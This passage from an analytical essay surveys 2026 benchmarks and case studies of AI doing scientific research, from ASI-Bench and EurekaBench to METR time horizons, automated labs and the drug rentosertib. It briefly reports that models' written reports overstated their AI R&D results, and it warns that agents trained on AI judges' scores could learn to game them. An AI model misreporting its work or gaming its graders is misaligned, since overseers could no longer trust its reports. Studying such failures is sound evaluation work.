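Researchers can avoid the shortage of old text by testing any current model on a discovery they have made but not yet published. In early 2025, José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tried this with Google's AI co-scientist, a system in which several AI agents propose, criticize and rank hypotheses.

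Penadés's group had spent years studying how certain pieces of DNA come to be in many different species of bacteria. These pieces travel in shells like those of viruses that infect bacteria. The group had found that the shells can attach to tails from different viruses, which lets the DNA enter different species. The paper reporting this was not yet public. Penadés gave the co-scientist a short description of the problem, and two days later it returned several hypotheses, with the right one at the top. Penadés was surprised enough to ask Google whether it had access to his computer, which it did not.

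New Scientist soon pointed out that much of the answer was already in print. The group's 2023 paper described how these pieces of DNA take virus tails, and the co-scientist's input included that paper. At the time, the researchers thought the DNA could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell. They later discovered it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés agreed that the parts had all been published, and he credited the system with putting them together.

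That makes it a good example of combinational creativity, and a useful one, since the experts had taken years to make the same connection. The system may have succeeded partly because it never adopted the assumption that had held the researchers back. We can't tell from the answer whether it saw past the assumption or just failed to notice it. Benrimoh's team regards the case as a proof of concept for its own test, although the step from the 2023 paper to the answer was much smaller than the step from Newton to Einstein.

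It is also a single case that became famous because it worked. If 50 laboratories tried the same thing, and each had a 4 percent chance of seeing its secret result somewhere in the list of hypotheses, on average two would have a striking success to report. A fairer trial would register every attempt in advance and seal the findings with a third party. Someone who didn't know the answer would write the problem description, and specialists from a neighboring field would make their own guesses from the same material. If the specialists often guessed correctly, the discovery was easier than it looked.

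A trial like that could start now with the strongest models, and each finding would have to stay secret only until the models had answered. A human would still choose the question, though. Penadés knew his was worth asking because his group had already spent years finding the answer.

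## Can AI carry out a research project without being told how?

Once researchers have a question worth asking, they have to choose a method, get it to work, notice when a result looks wrong and interpret what they find. Several groups published tests of these skills in 2026. The test projects run entirely on a computer, so an AI agent (a model that can run programs and act on the results) can do every step itself.

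### ASI-Bench

*ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how much help an agent needs. It has 60 research tasks in 11 fields, from astronomy to robotics. More than 40 experts spent over 31,000 hours building it, starting from about 1,300 ideas. Each task comes in four versions that have the same data, required results and scoring, and differ only in their instructions.

In the worked example, the agent receives snapshots of a pattern changing over time on a flat surface and has to predict how it will look later. The table shows what the agent receives in each version, with scores out of 100 for all 60 tasks.

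| Level | What the agent gets in the example | Average of 18 systems | GPT-5.6 Sol (highest setting) | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | The equation, the numerical method and the steps of the calculation | 50.91 | 71.78 | 72.29 |
| B2 | The type of equation and some suitable methods | 29.10 | 49.57 | 45.80 |
| B3 | Only the data, the goal and the required outputs | 26.62 | 51.60 | 40.70 |
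| B4 | The same as B3, plus irrelevant information | 26.99 | 50.41 | 42.39 |

The irrelevant information in B4 includes bad guesses about the equation and chatter about sports and semiconductor markets. It made almost no difference to the scores.

Each system is a model plus a harness, the software that lets the model run programs and keeps track of its work. The harness can affect scores a lot. MiMo V2.5 Pro averaged 16 points across the four levels in its own developer's harness and 23 in Anthropic's. Extra computation also helps. Without guidance, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40.86 at a lower setting and 51.60 at a higher one, while the cost of a run rose from about $684 to $1,550. No other system scored above 50 without guidance.

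### From a method to a procedure

Taking away all guidance costs the average system 24.3 points. Most of that loss comes at the first step, when the agent still knows the method but no longer has the details:

21.8 / 24.3 = 90 percent.

Removing the method as well lowers the score by only another 2.5 points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agents have less trouble choosing a method than turning it into a procedure that works. In the example, a suitable method describes the pattern as a sum of waves and moves it forward in small steps. The agent has to write a program that does this, choose the size of the steps, and stop small errors from growing until they swamp the pattern, and a mistake in any of these can ruin the prediction.

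A little guidance can be worse than none. Agents used the most computation at B2, about 6.9 million tokens per task, compared with 4.4 million at B1 and 5.4 million at B3. Zhou and colleagues suspect that an agent given only a general method works out the missing details by trial and error, when it might have found an easier approach by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher at B3 than at B2, which fits this explanation, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

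The 90 percent figure probably overstates the difficulty of working out a procedure, though. In the worked example, B1 provides the equation, while B2 only describes its ingredients. An agent at B2 therefore has to find the equation before solving it, which is part of scientific discovery. If many of the tasks work this way, the drop from B1 to B2 reflects the difficulty of finding the equation as well as that of working out the procedure.

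Agents may also lose some points because of how the tasks are scored. A program compares the agent's output with a reference result, and an agent that uses a different but valid procedure may get a different answer. Reviewers checked the tasks for this problem, and a prediction of a future pattern has only one right answer, but it is harder to be sure that all 60 tasks are free of the problem.

### Does ASI-Bench test for superintelligence?

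Despite the benchmark's name, a perfect score would not show that a system meets Genewein and colleagues' threshold for superintelligence, which is matching what tens of thousands of experts could do working together for a decade. Someone already knew how to produce the reference result for every task, and just 21 researchers contributed all 60 tasks. A perfect score would therefore show that one system could do what those 21 people could do across 11 fields, which is more than any individual could do.

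Zhou and colleagues also don't report any human scores. A physicist given only the data might score 90 on the physics tasks, or 40, so we can't tell whether 51.60 is above or below a specialist's level. The agents averaged less than an hour per task, but we can't judge the tasks' difficulty from that, because an agent can write a program in minutes that would take a person days.

The benchmark's name is best read as an aspiration. The benchmark is more useful for ruling out superintelligence than for demonstrating it, because a superintelligent system should do very well on research that 21 people have already done. A score of 52 is good evidence that a system isn't superintelligent, as long as the reference results are right. So far this evidence covers only older models, because Zhou and colleagues did not test any version of Claude Fable or GPT-6.

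### BixBench3

Large research projects are difficult for agents even with full instructions. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the raw data, objective and methods from 20 published studies in computational biology, but not the results. The agents had to reproduce 138 outputs, such as tables of genes that are more active in one group of cells than in another. A program compared each output with the published one and passed it if it scored at least 0.80 for similarity. Experts had reviewed sample outputs to find a pass mark that would preserve the main biological conclusion.

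The best of the 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced 48 percent of a study's outputs on average. Attempts took an average of 6.8 hours and cost $43. Models averaged 37 percent on studies with less than 50 gigabytes of data, but only 10 percent on those with more than 100.

Koch and colleagues suggest that early mistakes may accumulate over a long analysis, but their figures only partly support this. Of the outputs that agents produced directly from the raw data, 30 percent passed, compared with 44 percent of those one step further on and 24 percent of the later ones. If mistakes simply accumulated, the first figure would be the highest. Perhaps small discrepancies can make a table of raw counts fail while hardly affecting the comparison based on it.

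Newer models have barely improved on the August result. On Edison Scientific's leaderboard, *BixBench3* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon leads with 52.3 percent, Claude Fable 5.1 is second with 51.5, and GPT-6 Astra has 49.2. The benchmark has only 20 studies, so differences this small could easily be luck. The models may also be approaching the highest achievable score, because some of the original papers may contain errors or leave out details of their methods. Koch and colleagues acknowledge this problem but don't estimate its size. Paying human bioinformaticians to attempt the same tasks would be one way to estimate it.

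### Good predictions, fewer insights

BixBench3 supplies the method and ASI-Bench grades the result, so neither shows whether an agent understands what it has found. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to grade understanding separately. Its 26 tasks, built with ten scientists, cover six fields and are based on problems that researchers have only partly solved. In one, different models of the same fusion reactor predict different amounts of power, and the agent has to find out why. In another, it has to explain how Antarctic ice shelves deform.

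The agent gets a simulator, one powerful graphics processor and four hours to run experiments. It then submits an explanation, a program that makes predictions from it, and a log of its experiments. The submission gets three grades:

- **Constraints:** whether the explanation respects basic scientific assumptions in the field.
- **Predictive accuracy:** how well the program predicts measurements that the agent has not seen.
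- **Insight:** how many of the experts' questions the explanation can answer. There are 306 across the 26 tasks, such as why ice resists compression and stretching differently.

Two AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judge the constraints and insights, and can use the simulator to do so. The human scores come from the explanations scientists have found so far.

| | Predictive accuracy | Insight | Tasks that failed the constraints |
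|---|---|---|---|
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.7% | 26.9% | 16 of 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 of 26 |

The best agents predict almost as well as the scientists but explain much less. Experts who read some of the logs found that agents often treated the task as a data-fitting exercise. In one neuroscience task, an agent adjusted the strength of nerve connections until its model gave the desired response, then presented the result as an explanation. On the fusion problem, Claude Fable 5.1 recognized that one effect might be an artifact of the simulation but didn't run the experiment that would have settled the question. A fusion expert thought its work was closer to that of a master's student than that of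 a researcher.

The comparison favors the scientists in some ways. They had much longer than four hours, and many of the questions come from their own findings. An agent that made a different discovery, even an important one, would get no credit for it.

The AI judges favor the agents. Geng and colleagues' experts thought some verdicts were too generous. When the judges graded the submissions without the simulator, Claude Fable 5.1's insight score fell from 42.4 to 22.7 percent. Nearly half of its credit had therefore depended on what a judge could work out from the agent's explanation rather than on what the agent had established itself.

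Part of the gap may come from what the agents were trying to do. When Geng and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 the insight questions in advance on two of the problems, insight's contribution to its overall score rose by 32.5 points on one and 15.8 on the other. The agent could evidently find more than it had looked for. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to use it as an assistant, but researchers rarely know in advance which questions a discovery will answer.

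### TruthInsightBench

Another way to grade open-ended work is to judge the evidence rather than compare the result with an expected answer. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) uses data from 40 published studies in ten fields. The agent gets the data and a neutral objective, and decides for itself what to claim. An AI judge scores each claim on 29 items in six categories, giving credit only for tests the agent has run, not for suggestions of further work.

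| Category | Share of available points |
|---|---|
| Novelty | 83–87% |
| Evidence that others can trace and check | 78–81% |
| Saying what would prove the claim wrong | 29–33% |
| Control tests, including rival explanations | 11–16% |
| Whether the result survives changes in data or method | 9–14% |
| Whether the claim holds in other datasets | Below 1% |

Four agents scored between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100 overall. They were good at producing new claims and documenting them, but rarely tried to disprove them. Geng and colleagues' experts found the same pattern in the EurekaBench logs. The score in the lowest category is partly a result of the benchmark's design, because some tasks include only one dataset.

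All four agents ran on the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, with its extended reasoning turned off. On ASI-Bench, this model scored about 25 without guidance, less than half the best system's score. The near tie therefore shows that a better harness made little difference to a fairly weak model. We can't infer from it whether the strongest models would run control tests, so an obvious next step would be to repeat the experiment with one of them.

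### Research on AI itself

AI companies want their systems to do AI research, and if those systems could build better successors, the results would matter far beyond the companies. AI research also suits this kind of test because its experiments are programs. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* describes a new benchmark in which agents have 12 hours to work on each of 25 machine learning problems and must design their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell short of the target.

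Owen and Bye (2026) describe a harder test from Epoch AI in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. They chose a recent human invention that the tested models had never seen, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. The models had to invent a technique that improved performance as much. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models' written reports overstated these results.

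Two newer models already had information about the human technique, so their results are not evidence of originality. They did better but still did not fully solve the task, which supports the main finding of ASI-Bench that having a method did not guarantee that a model could make it work.

The 15 percent figure makes the models look worse than a fair comparison would. Epoch AI compared them with a single published success, but most ideas that human researchers try never lead to one. Human researchers with the same budget and deadline, and no knowledge of the technique, might also have achieved only a fraction of its gain.

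In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet published. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each question, and the original authors graded the results. The evaluation resembles Penadés's experiment with the co-scientist, except that the agents had to do the research as well as suggest an answer.

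The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both of their papers. According to R&D World, the agents kept pursuing weak hypotheses and struggled to use reviewers' comments, and their papers received "reject" and "strong reject" scores. The post *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that benchmarks with easily checked answers had hidden this weakness, and that people had mistaken success on them for a sign that AI was close to automating its own development.

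Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have spent months on a question may judge someone else's answer harshly. NeurIPS also rejects about three quarters of the papers that humans submit, so a rejection alone doesn't show that the work is below a professional standard. The reasons for these rejections are more informative, because a human supervisor would probably have stopped the weak hypotheses early.

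### Choosing between proposals

A researcher who can recognize a weak idea saves the time it would have taken to test it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested only this skill, by giving models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. The human figure is well below 100 percent because experts often disagree about which research is worth doing.

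Someone who guessed at random would get 50 percent, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) = 5.2 percentage points.

The best model was therefore about 1.9 standard errors above chance. That margin overstates the evidence of skill, because the best of several models would usually score above 50 percent even if all of them were guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The test's 92 pairs are too few to rank models this close together, but enough to show that none of them is near the human level.

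METR reached a similar result with different tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, was not surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks.

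### METR's time horizon

These results sit awkwardly beside the best-known chart of AI progress, which METR also publishes. The chart shows each model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human, and the model itself may be much faster. METR runs a model on many tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

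P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same curve used in educational testing, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. If we set β to 1 for simplicity, a model with a horizon of 27 hours has an 80 percent chance of success on a task of about 7 hours and a 20 percent chance on one of 108 hours.

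*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, the horizon was about an hour.

It is tempting to extend the line. Ten years of work at 2,000 hours a year is 20,000 hours, or 741 times the present horizon. That takes 9.5 doublings, and

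9.5 × 3.6 months = 34 months,

so AI would be able to carry out a decade-long research program by about September 2029. The arithmetic is fine, but it assumes that a ten-year program is just a very long version of METR's tasks.

Suppose the program did consist of 741 pieces of 27 hours each, and a model had an independent 50 percent chance of completing each one correctly. If it could check every piece and try again after a failure, it would need about 1,500 attempts in all, an average of two per piece, which would be practical. If it could not tell which pieces had failed, its chance of getting all 741 right would be about 1 in 10^223. Real projects fall between these cases, because a failed piece doesn't always ruin the rest and mistakes sometimes become apparent later. But the result depends heavily on whether the model can tell good work from bad, and METR's checkable tasks provide little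 evidence about this.

How the work is graded matters even on short tasks, since code can pass every test and still be something nobody would want to use. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents' performance drops substantially when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

Human times also become less certain as tasks get longer. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its suite that took eight hours or more. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the uncertainty range was 2.3 times the estimate. An error of that size would move the September 2029 date by only about four months, a much smaller problem than the difference between the tasks and real research. A decade-long program changes direction as results come in and often needs laboratory work, and day-long computer tasks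 can't show how a model would handle either.

### Is the gap closing?

One reading of all this is that AI has a lasting weakness in scientific judgment, so models can run experiments but are poor at deciding which to run and what the results mean. A plausible reason is that this judgment is harder to train. Companies have made models much better at coding and mathematics by letting them practice on problems that a computer can mark, as Newsroom America explains. That method is more difficult to use when success is hard to define or takes years to confirm, and both are true of a new research direction. Hong's finding that none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee also fits this reading.

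Another interpretation is that judgment is improving as other abilities have, only later. EurekaBench offers some support for this. Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.1, the insight score rose by 15.5 points, while predictive accuracy rose by only 4.7. Claude Fable 5.1 still trails the human scientists by about 27 points on insight, but two more gains of the same size would close that gap. OpenAI's models, however, improved more at forecasting than at explaining. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, predictive accuracy rose by 5.5 points and insight by 3.5.

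People who expect the gap to close often point to progress inside AI companies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimates progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, concluded in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realized, and was improving faster. Outsiders can't check much of the underlying evidence. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

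Even if the estimate is right, a doubling doesn't require good judgment from AI. Suppose that AI makes a share f of the research work almost instantaneous and humans do the rest at their usual speed. The whole process then becomes

1 / (1 − f)

times as fast. If f is one half, research goes twice as fast, and the half that AI does could consist entirely of coding and running experiments that humans have chosen. A fivefold increase would require AI to take over 80 percent of the work and a tenfold increase 90 percent. It would be hard to get that far without handing over many of the decisions about what to try next. A speedup on that scale would be much better evidence of judgment than the one METR has estimated.

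Geng and colleagues suggest training agents to discover insights by rewarding them for testing their explanations and backing them with experiments. If this worked, the weakness would be due to training rather than a limit of the technology. But a person or program has to decide when to give the reward. EurekaBench's AI judges already score some work too highly, and an agent trained on their scores might learn to write explanations that score well without getting better at science.

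## Does a good design on paper show that the thing can be built?

An AI agent that works entirely on a computer can find out within minutes whether its program runs, but an engineer who designs a physical object has to wait until someone builds it to learn whether it works. Engineering is an attractive test of superhuman ability because that result doesn't depend on what examiners thought of the drawings, so the test needs no answer key.

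It is also a harder test than an exam. An exam gives credit for each correct answer, but a design usually needs every essential detail to be right at once. Suppose a design has 20 essential details and the designer gets each one right 95 percent of the time. On an exam about those details the designer would score 95 percent, but the chance that the object works the first time is only

0.95^20 = 36 percent.

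Real engineers find the faults in a first version and build another, so the number of attempts matters as well as the final result.

### Benchmarks that stop at the written plan

OpenAI has published two benchmarks that test scientific work without anyone building anything. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, describes 750 tasks that 173 scientists wrote about everyday work in biology and drug development, such as planning an experiment or working out why one failed. The model gives a single written answer and cannot ask questions or see a result. A grader compares the answer with an expert's checklist, which has 25 items on average, and passes it if it earns 70 percent of the points.

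*Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports that the best of the five models tested, OpenAI's specialized GPT-Rosalind, passed 36.1 percent of the tasks. Pass rates were lower for the work closest to engineering, at 30.7 percent on design and prediction tasks and 24 percent on tasks where the answer had to be an exact sequence or structure. Exact answers are easier to fail on a technicality, but someone building the design would need them.

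The pass mark is lenient by engineering standards. If all 25 items carried equal weight, an answer could miss seven and still pass. Seven omissions may not matter much in a summary of the evidence, but a single omission could ruin the result in a plan for joining pieces of DNA. The checklist can also be too strict, since a plan its author didn't think of might work.

The other benchmark, *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), covers physics, chemistry and biology. One part has short-answer questions at the level of the international science olympiads, and the other has open-ended problems like those a PhD scientist meets during research. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 77 percent on the first part and 25 percent on the second. It also acknowledges that the benchmark leaves out original hypotheses and work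 with real experimental equipment. Today's leading models are newer than any of those tested and would probably score higher on both benchmarks, but higher scores still wouldn't show whether the models' plans work.

### Tacit knowledge

One reason to doubt a written plan is that it may leave out tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing or from colleagues and never fully write down. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. He found that nobody had succeeded from written sources alone, and that every group with a working laser had been in contact with people who had already built one.

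Biology has similar problems. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which finished in 2021, set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers but managed to repeat only 50. None of the 193 experiments had a published description complete enough for the team to plan a repeat without asking the original authors. The authors could have written down some of the missing information, so not all of it was tacit. When a repeat gives a different result, the original finding may also be wrong.

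It is hard to say in advance how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is for AI. A system that learned from text can't have learned what nobody wrote down, but it has learned from far more methods, manuals and troubleshooting advice than any person could read, and one laboratory's unwritten trick may be in another's manual. Using robots also requires people to put their skills into words, because somebody has to specify how fast to stir and how long to wait.

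### A test with lactose-free milk

A full-task test could measure this barrier safely. Dairies make lactose-free milk by adding an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction) to break down the milk sugar. An enzyme that worked faster in cold milk would be useful and harmless. The numbers in the rules below are invented, but a real test would need all of the rules.

| Rule | In the milk test | Problem it prevents |
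|---|---|---|
| Target fixed in advance | Remove 99% of the lactose at 5 °C in 12 hours, at a dose with which the best commercial enzyme takes 24 | Choosing a target that the result happens to meet |
| Published sources only | Papers, patents and public databases | Trade secrets from an enzyme company |
| Separate builder | An outside laboratory makes exactly what the instructions specify and logs every question | Skilled staff who quietly correct the design |
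| Budget | 200 enzymes in five rounds over six months | Success through sheer number of attempts |
| Human baseline | Enzyme engineers with the same sources, laboratory and budget | Mistaking an easy target for a hard one |
| Full record | All 200 results, including failures | Reporting only the successes |

The US government's Nth Country Experiment used the same restriction to published sources in the 1960s to test whether outsiders could design a nuclear weapon. The human engineers should work without AI, because otherwise the comparison would become an uplift trial, which measures how much AI help adds.

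The rule requiring a separate builder is the hardest to enforce. A good technician will want to fix an obviously wrong temperature, and the AI would then get credit for the technician's tacit knowledge. An automated laboratory won't correct a temperature by itself, but its standard procedures incorporate years of its staff's experience. One solution is to have two laboratories build the same design, one that specializes in enzymes and one that doesn't. If only the specialists succeed, the instructions were incomplete.

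The laboratory should also make the top-scoring enzyme again and retest it. Even if none of the 200 enzymes is better than the commercial one, a typical measurement error of 10 percent will make the best of them look about 27 percent better by chance.

A third competitor would be worth adding, an ordinary optimization program that chooses each round of experiments from the previous results and uses no knowledge of enzymes. If it did as well as the AI, the AI's reading would have added nothing. Even if the AI clearly beat every competitor, that wouldn't demonstrate superintelligence, because human teams routinely improve enzymes.

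### GPT-5 in an automated laboratory

The closest real case is *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (February 2026), in which Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The task was to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. According to OpenAI, the mixture's many interacting ingredients make it hard to guess whether a small change will help or hurt.

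GPT-5 designed batches of mixtures, robots made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds in six months, they tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. The best one made a standard fluorescent protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the previous record of $698, with a 27 percent higher yield. Only two of the 480 plates had basic design errors, one of them from a unit conversion bug that left every well with nothing but two sugars. But software had already rejected other faulty designs, which is why the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many as it needed.

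GPT-5 chose the ingredients and amounts, interpreted the results and suggested new ingredients, several of which ended up in the best mixtures. Some of its suggestions matched key ingredients in the record-holding recipe, which the team had not yet shown it. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' procedures, prepared and loaded the materials, and fixed solutions that the machines couldn't dispense accurately. They also improved the bacterial extract and the DNA template. Before the fourth round, they gave GPT-5 internet access, more detailed data and the paper reporting the record-holding recipe. Performance then jumped, but they had changed so much at once that nobody can tell what caused the improvement.

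We can roughly divide the savings using figures from the paper. A liter of the old mixture cost $1,676, including about $1,530 for extract and DNA. A liter of the new one cost

$422 × 3.04 grams = $1,283,

including about $1,200 for extract and DNA. Smaller doses of those two ingredients therefore account for over 80 percent of the saving per liter. The robots added them in standard amounts, so GPT-5 apparently didn't choose the doses. With the old doses and the new yield, the protein would have cost about $530 a gram, a saving of 24 percent instead of 40. That is probably a little unfair to GPT-5, which had to find a mixture that yielded more protein from less extract.

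Another weakness of the comparison with the record is that Smith and colleagues took the old recipe's yield from the other team's paper instead of making that recipe in their own laboratory. Small practical differences can greatly affect the yield. The winning mixture yielded 3.04 grams per liter in small tubes that staff filled by hand, but only 0.29 in the robots' plates, probably because less oxygen reached it there. The old recipe shows a similar tenfold drop. This effect was already in print, so an AI could have read about it, but it shows how a correct recipe can fail in the wrong container.

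Compared with the milk test, this experiment had a measurable goal, a real product and a good count of attempts. It lacked a comparison with a human team or an optimization program given the same robots and budget. With nearly 30,000 attempts, either might have beaten the record too.

### Comparisons with chemists and ordinary software

Chemists at the University of Liverpool have made both missing comparisons on other problems. Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026) combined language models with a standard optimization program and tested the combinations on producing hydrogen with light and on a simulated game of pétanque. The combinations beat the program alone, so the models' knowledge helped. Yeow, Xiao and colleagues compared models with human chemists in *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, and the title states their conclusion.

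A headline from the University of Rochester describes how language models helped narrow a search for a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction, from 360,000 possibilities to ten experiments. The 360,000 figure makes this sound more impressive than it is, because no chemist would test every possibility. The fair comparison is with the best catalyst a chemist could find in ten experiments.

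Other projects have made or tried to make new materials. An MIT system that combined AI models with robots tested hundreds of compositions over several months and found an eight-element fuel-cell catalyst that performs well with less precious metal. In 2023, researchers at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days. Other chemists doubted that the compounds were new or that the laboratory had identified them correctly. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, notes that a correction in January 2026 revised the claims about what the laboratory had made and whether it was new. The review accepts the A-Lab's work as evidence that the parts of such a laboratory can work together, but does not accept its count of new materials.

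The A-Lab dispute weakens the idea that a physical test needs no human judges. A cheap test can show whether milk contains lactose, but identifying a gray powder requires someone to interpret an instrument's reading. If the same software designs the compound and identifies it, an error in the software's chemistry can affect both steps.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, has gone further than any other case here. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the drug. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes the early work in enough detail to separate the AI's part from the scientists'.

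| Stage | AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Ranked a protein called TNIK first | Selected patient data, limited the search to one class of proteins and filtered for novelty |
| Designing molecules | Ran 30 generative models in parallel | Chose where on TNIK the drug should attach and which features it needed |
| Making and improving them | Scored and refined candidates | Chose which to make, then made and tested them |
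| Clinical trials | Predicted outcomes | Ran the trials |

TNIK was a reasonable but not an obvious choice. Researchers had already linked it to processes that cause scarring, and others had made drugs against it for cancer, but nobody had studied it as a target in this disease. Insilico had tested its target-finding software much as people propose to test AI with relativity, by training it on data from before a certain date and checking whether it predicted the targets that drug companies later pursued.

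The first molecules attached strongly to TNIK, as intended, but they were not yet usable as drugs because liver enzymes broke them down too quickly and they hardly dissolved. The team needed further rounds of design and testing to fix this. It still had a candidate ready for the final safety studies before human trials about 18 months after it began looking for a target. Insilico Medicine (2026) says that reaching this point usually takes two and a half to four years, and that its programs typically make and test only 60 to 200 molecules.

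The main evidence that rentosertib works is a 12-week trial with 71 patients in China. Patients on the highest single daily dose could breathe out 98.4 milliliters more air in one breath at the end than at the start, on average, while those on placebo lost 20.3. The difference is 118.7 milliliters. But AJMC, a medical news outlet, reports that there were only 18 patients in that group and 17 on placebo. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 200 milliliters, which is my assumption, the standard error of the difference is

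200 × √(1/18 + 1/17) = 68 milliliters.

The result would then be about 1.8 standard errors from zero. It also comes from the best of three dose groups, in a trial mainly meant to check safety. The result is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than "AI-designed drug improves lung function" suggests.

The Phase 3 trial, usually the last before approval, should settle the question. Insilico announced its start in July 2026, and it will follow 320 patients for a year. With half of them on placebo and the same assumed variation, the standard error would fall to about 22 milliliters, small enough for an effect of the same size to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

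Even a complete success would be little evidence of what general-purpose models can do, because Insilico used specialized software that its own scientists configured. It also wouldn't show that AI can make drug development fast, because getting from a target to an approved drug can take more than a decade. The AI may have saved one to three years at the beginning, but most of the remaining time goes to trials.

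### Who made the discovery?

Descriptions of rentosertib differ widely in how much they credit AI. *AI Meets IPF*, a post about the 12-week trial, describes the target and drug design as "discovered entirely using artificial intelligence". According to the law firm Steptoe, Insilico's two US patents on the drug name only human inventors.

American law encourages companies to credit human scientists in their patents. A federal court ruled in 2022 that only people can be inventors, and Patent Office guidance from November 2025 treats AI systems as instruments that human inventors use. Steptoe points out that if a court decided that the AI had conceived the molecule, there might be no human to name instead, and the patent could be invalid. A company like Insilico therefore has a reason to emphasize the AI to investors and the scientists to the Patent Office. Both accounts can be true, but anyone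 who wants to know what the AI can do should read both.

RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) predicted disputes like this. It argued that once researchers exchange ideas with a language model, it is hard to work out afterward how much of a discovery to credit to the model. Better records would solve part of the problem, since a laboratory could log who proposed each step before anyone knew whether it would work. But to find out whether the AI's contribution was necessary, someone would have to repeat the project without it, and few companies will pay to develop a drug they already have.

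### Slow experiments and unlucky ideas

Every test of this kind is limited by cost and time. Carnegie Mellon University's automated laboratory has $50 million worth of equipment, according to an interview in Scientific American. Chemistry World reports that a new catalyst can take between ten and 25 years to go from discovery to large-scale use. If METR's time horizon for AI keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold during even a one-year trial, so the results will be for a system that is long out of date.

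A good idea can also fail for reasons unrelated to its quality. In the 1990s, the biochemist Katalin Karikó wanted to use messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making proteins, to prevent blood clots after heart surgery. Her reasoning about clots was sound, but the plan would have failed a test in 1995 because synthetic RNA caused severe inflammation. Karikó and the immunologist Drew Weissman later found that changing one of the RNA's building blocks largely prevented the inflammation, and the Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines rely on that discovery.

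A single project is therefore a poor test of the designer. Suppose a strong designer's projects succeed half the time and a weak designer's succeed one time in ten. One failure hardly distinguishes them, since both fail often. Over ten projects, the strong designer has a 95 percent chance of at least three successes, and the weak one has only a 7 percent chance. A large AI company could afford ten enzyme projects and could finish them within a year. Ten drug projects would take a decade or more and cost billions of dollars.

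## Would engineering a weapon from published literature demonstrate superintelligence?

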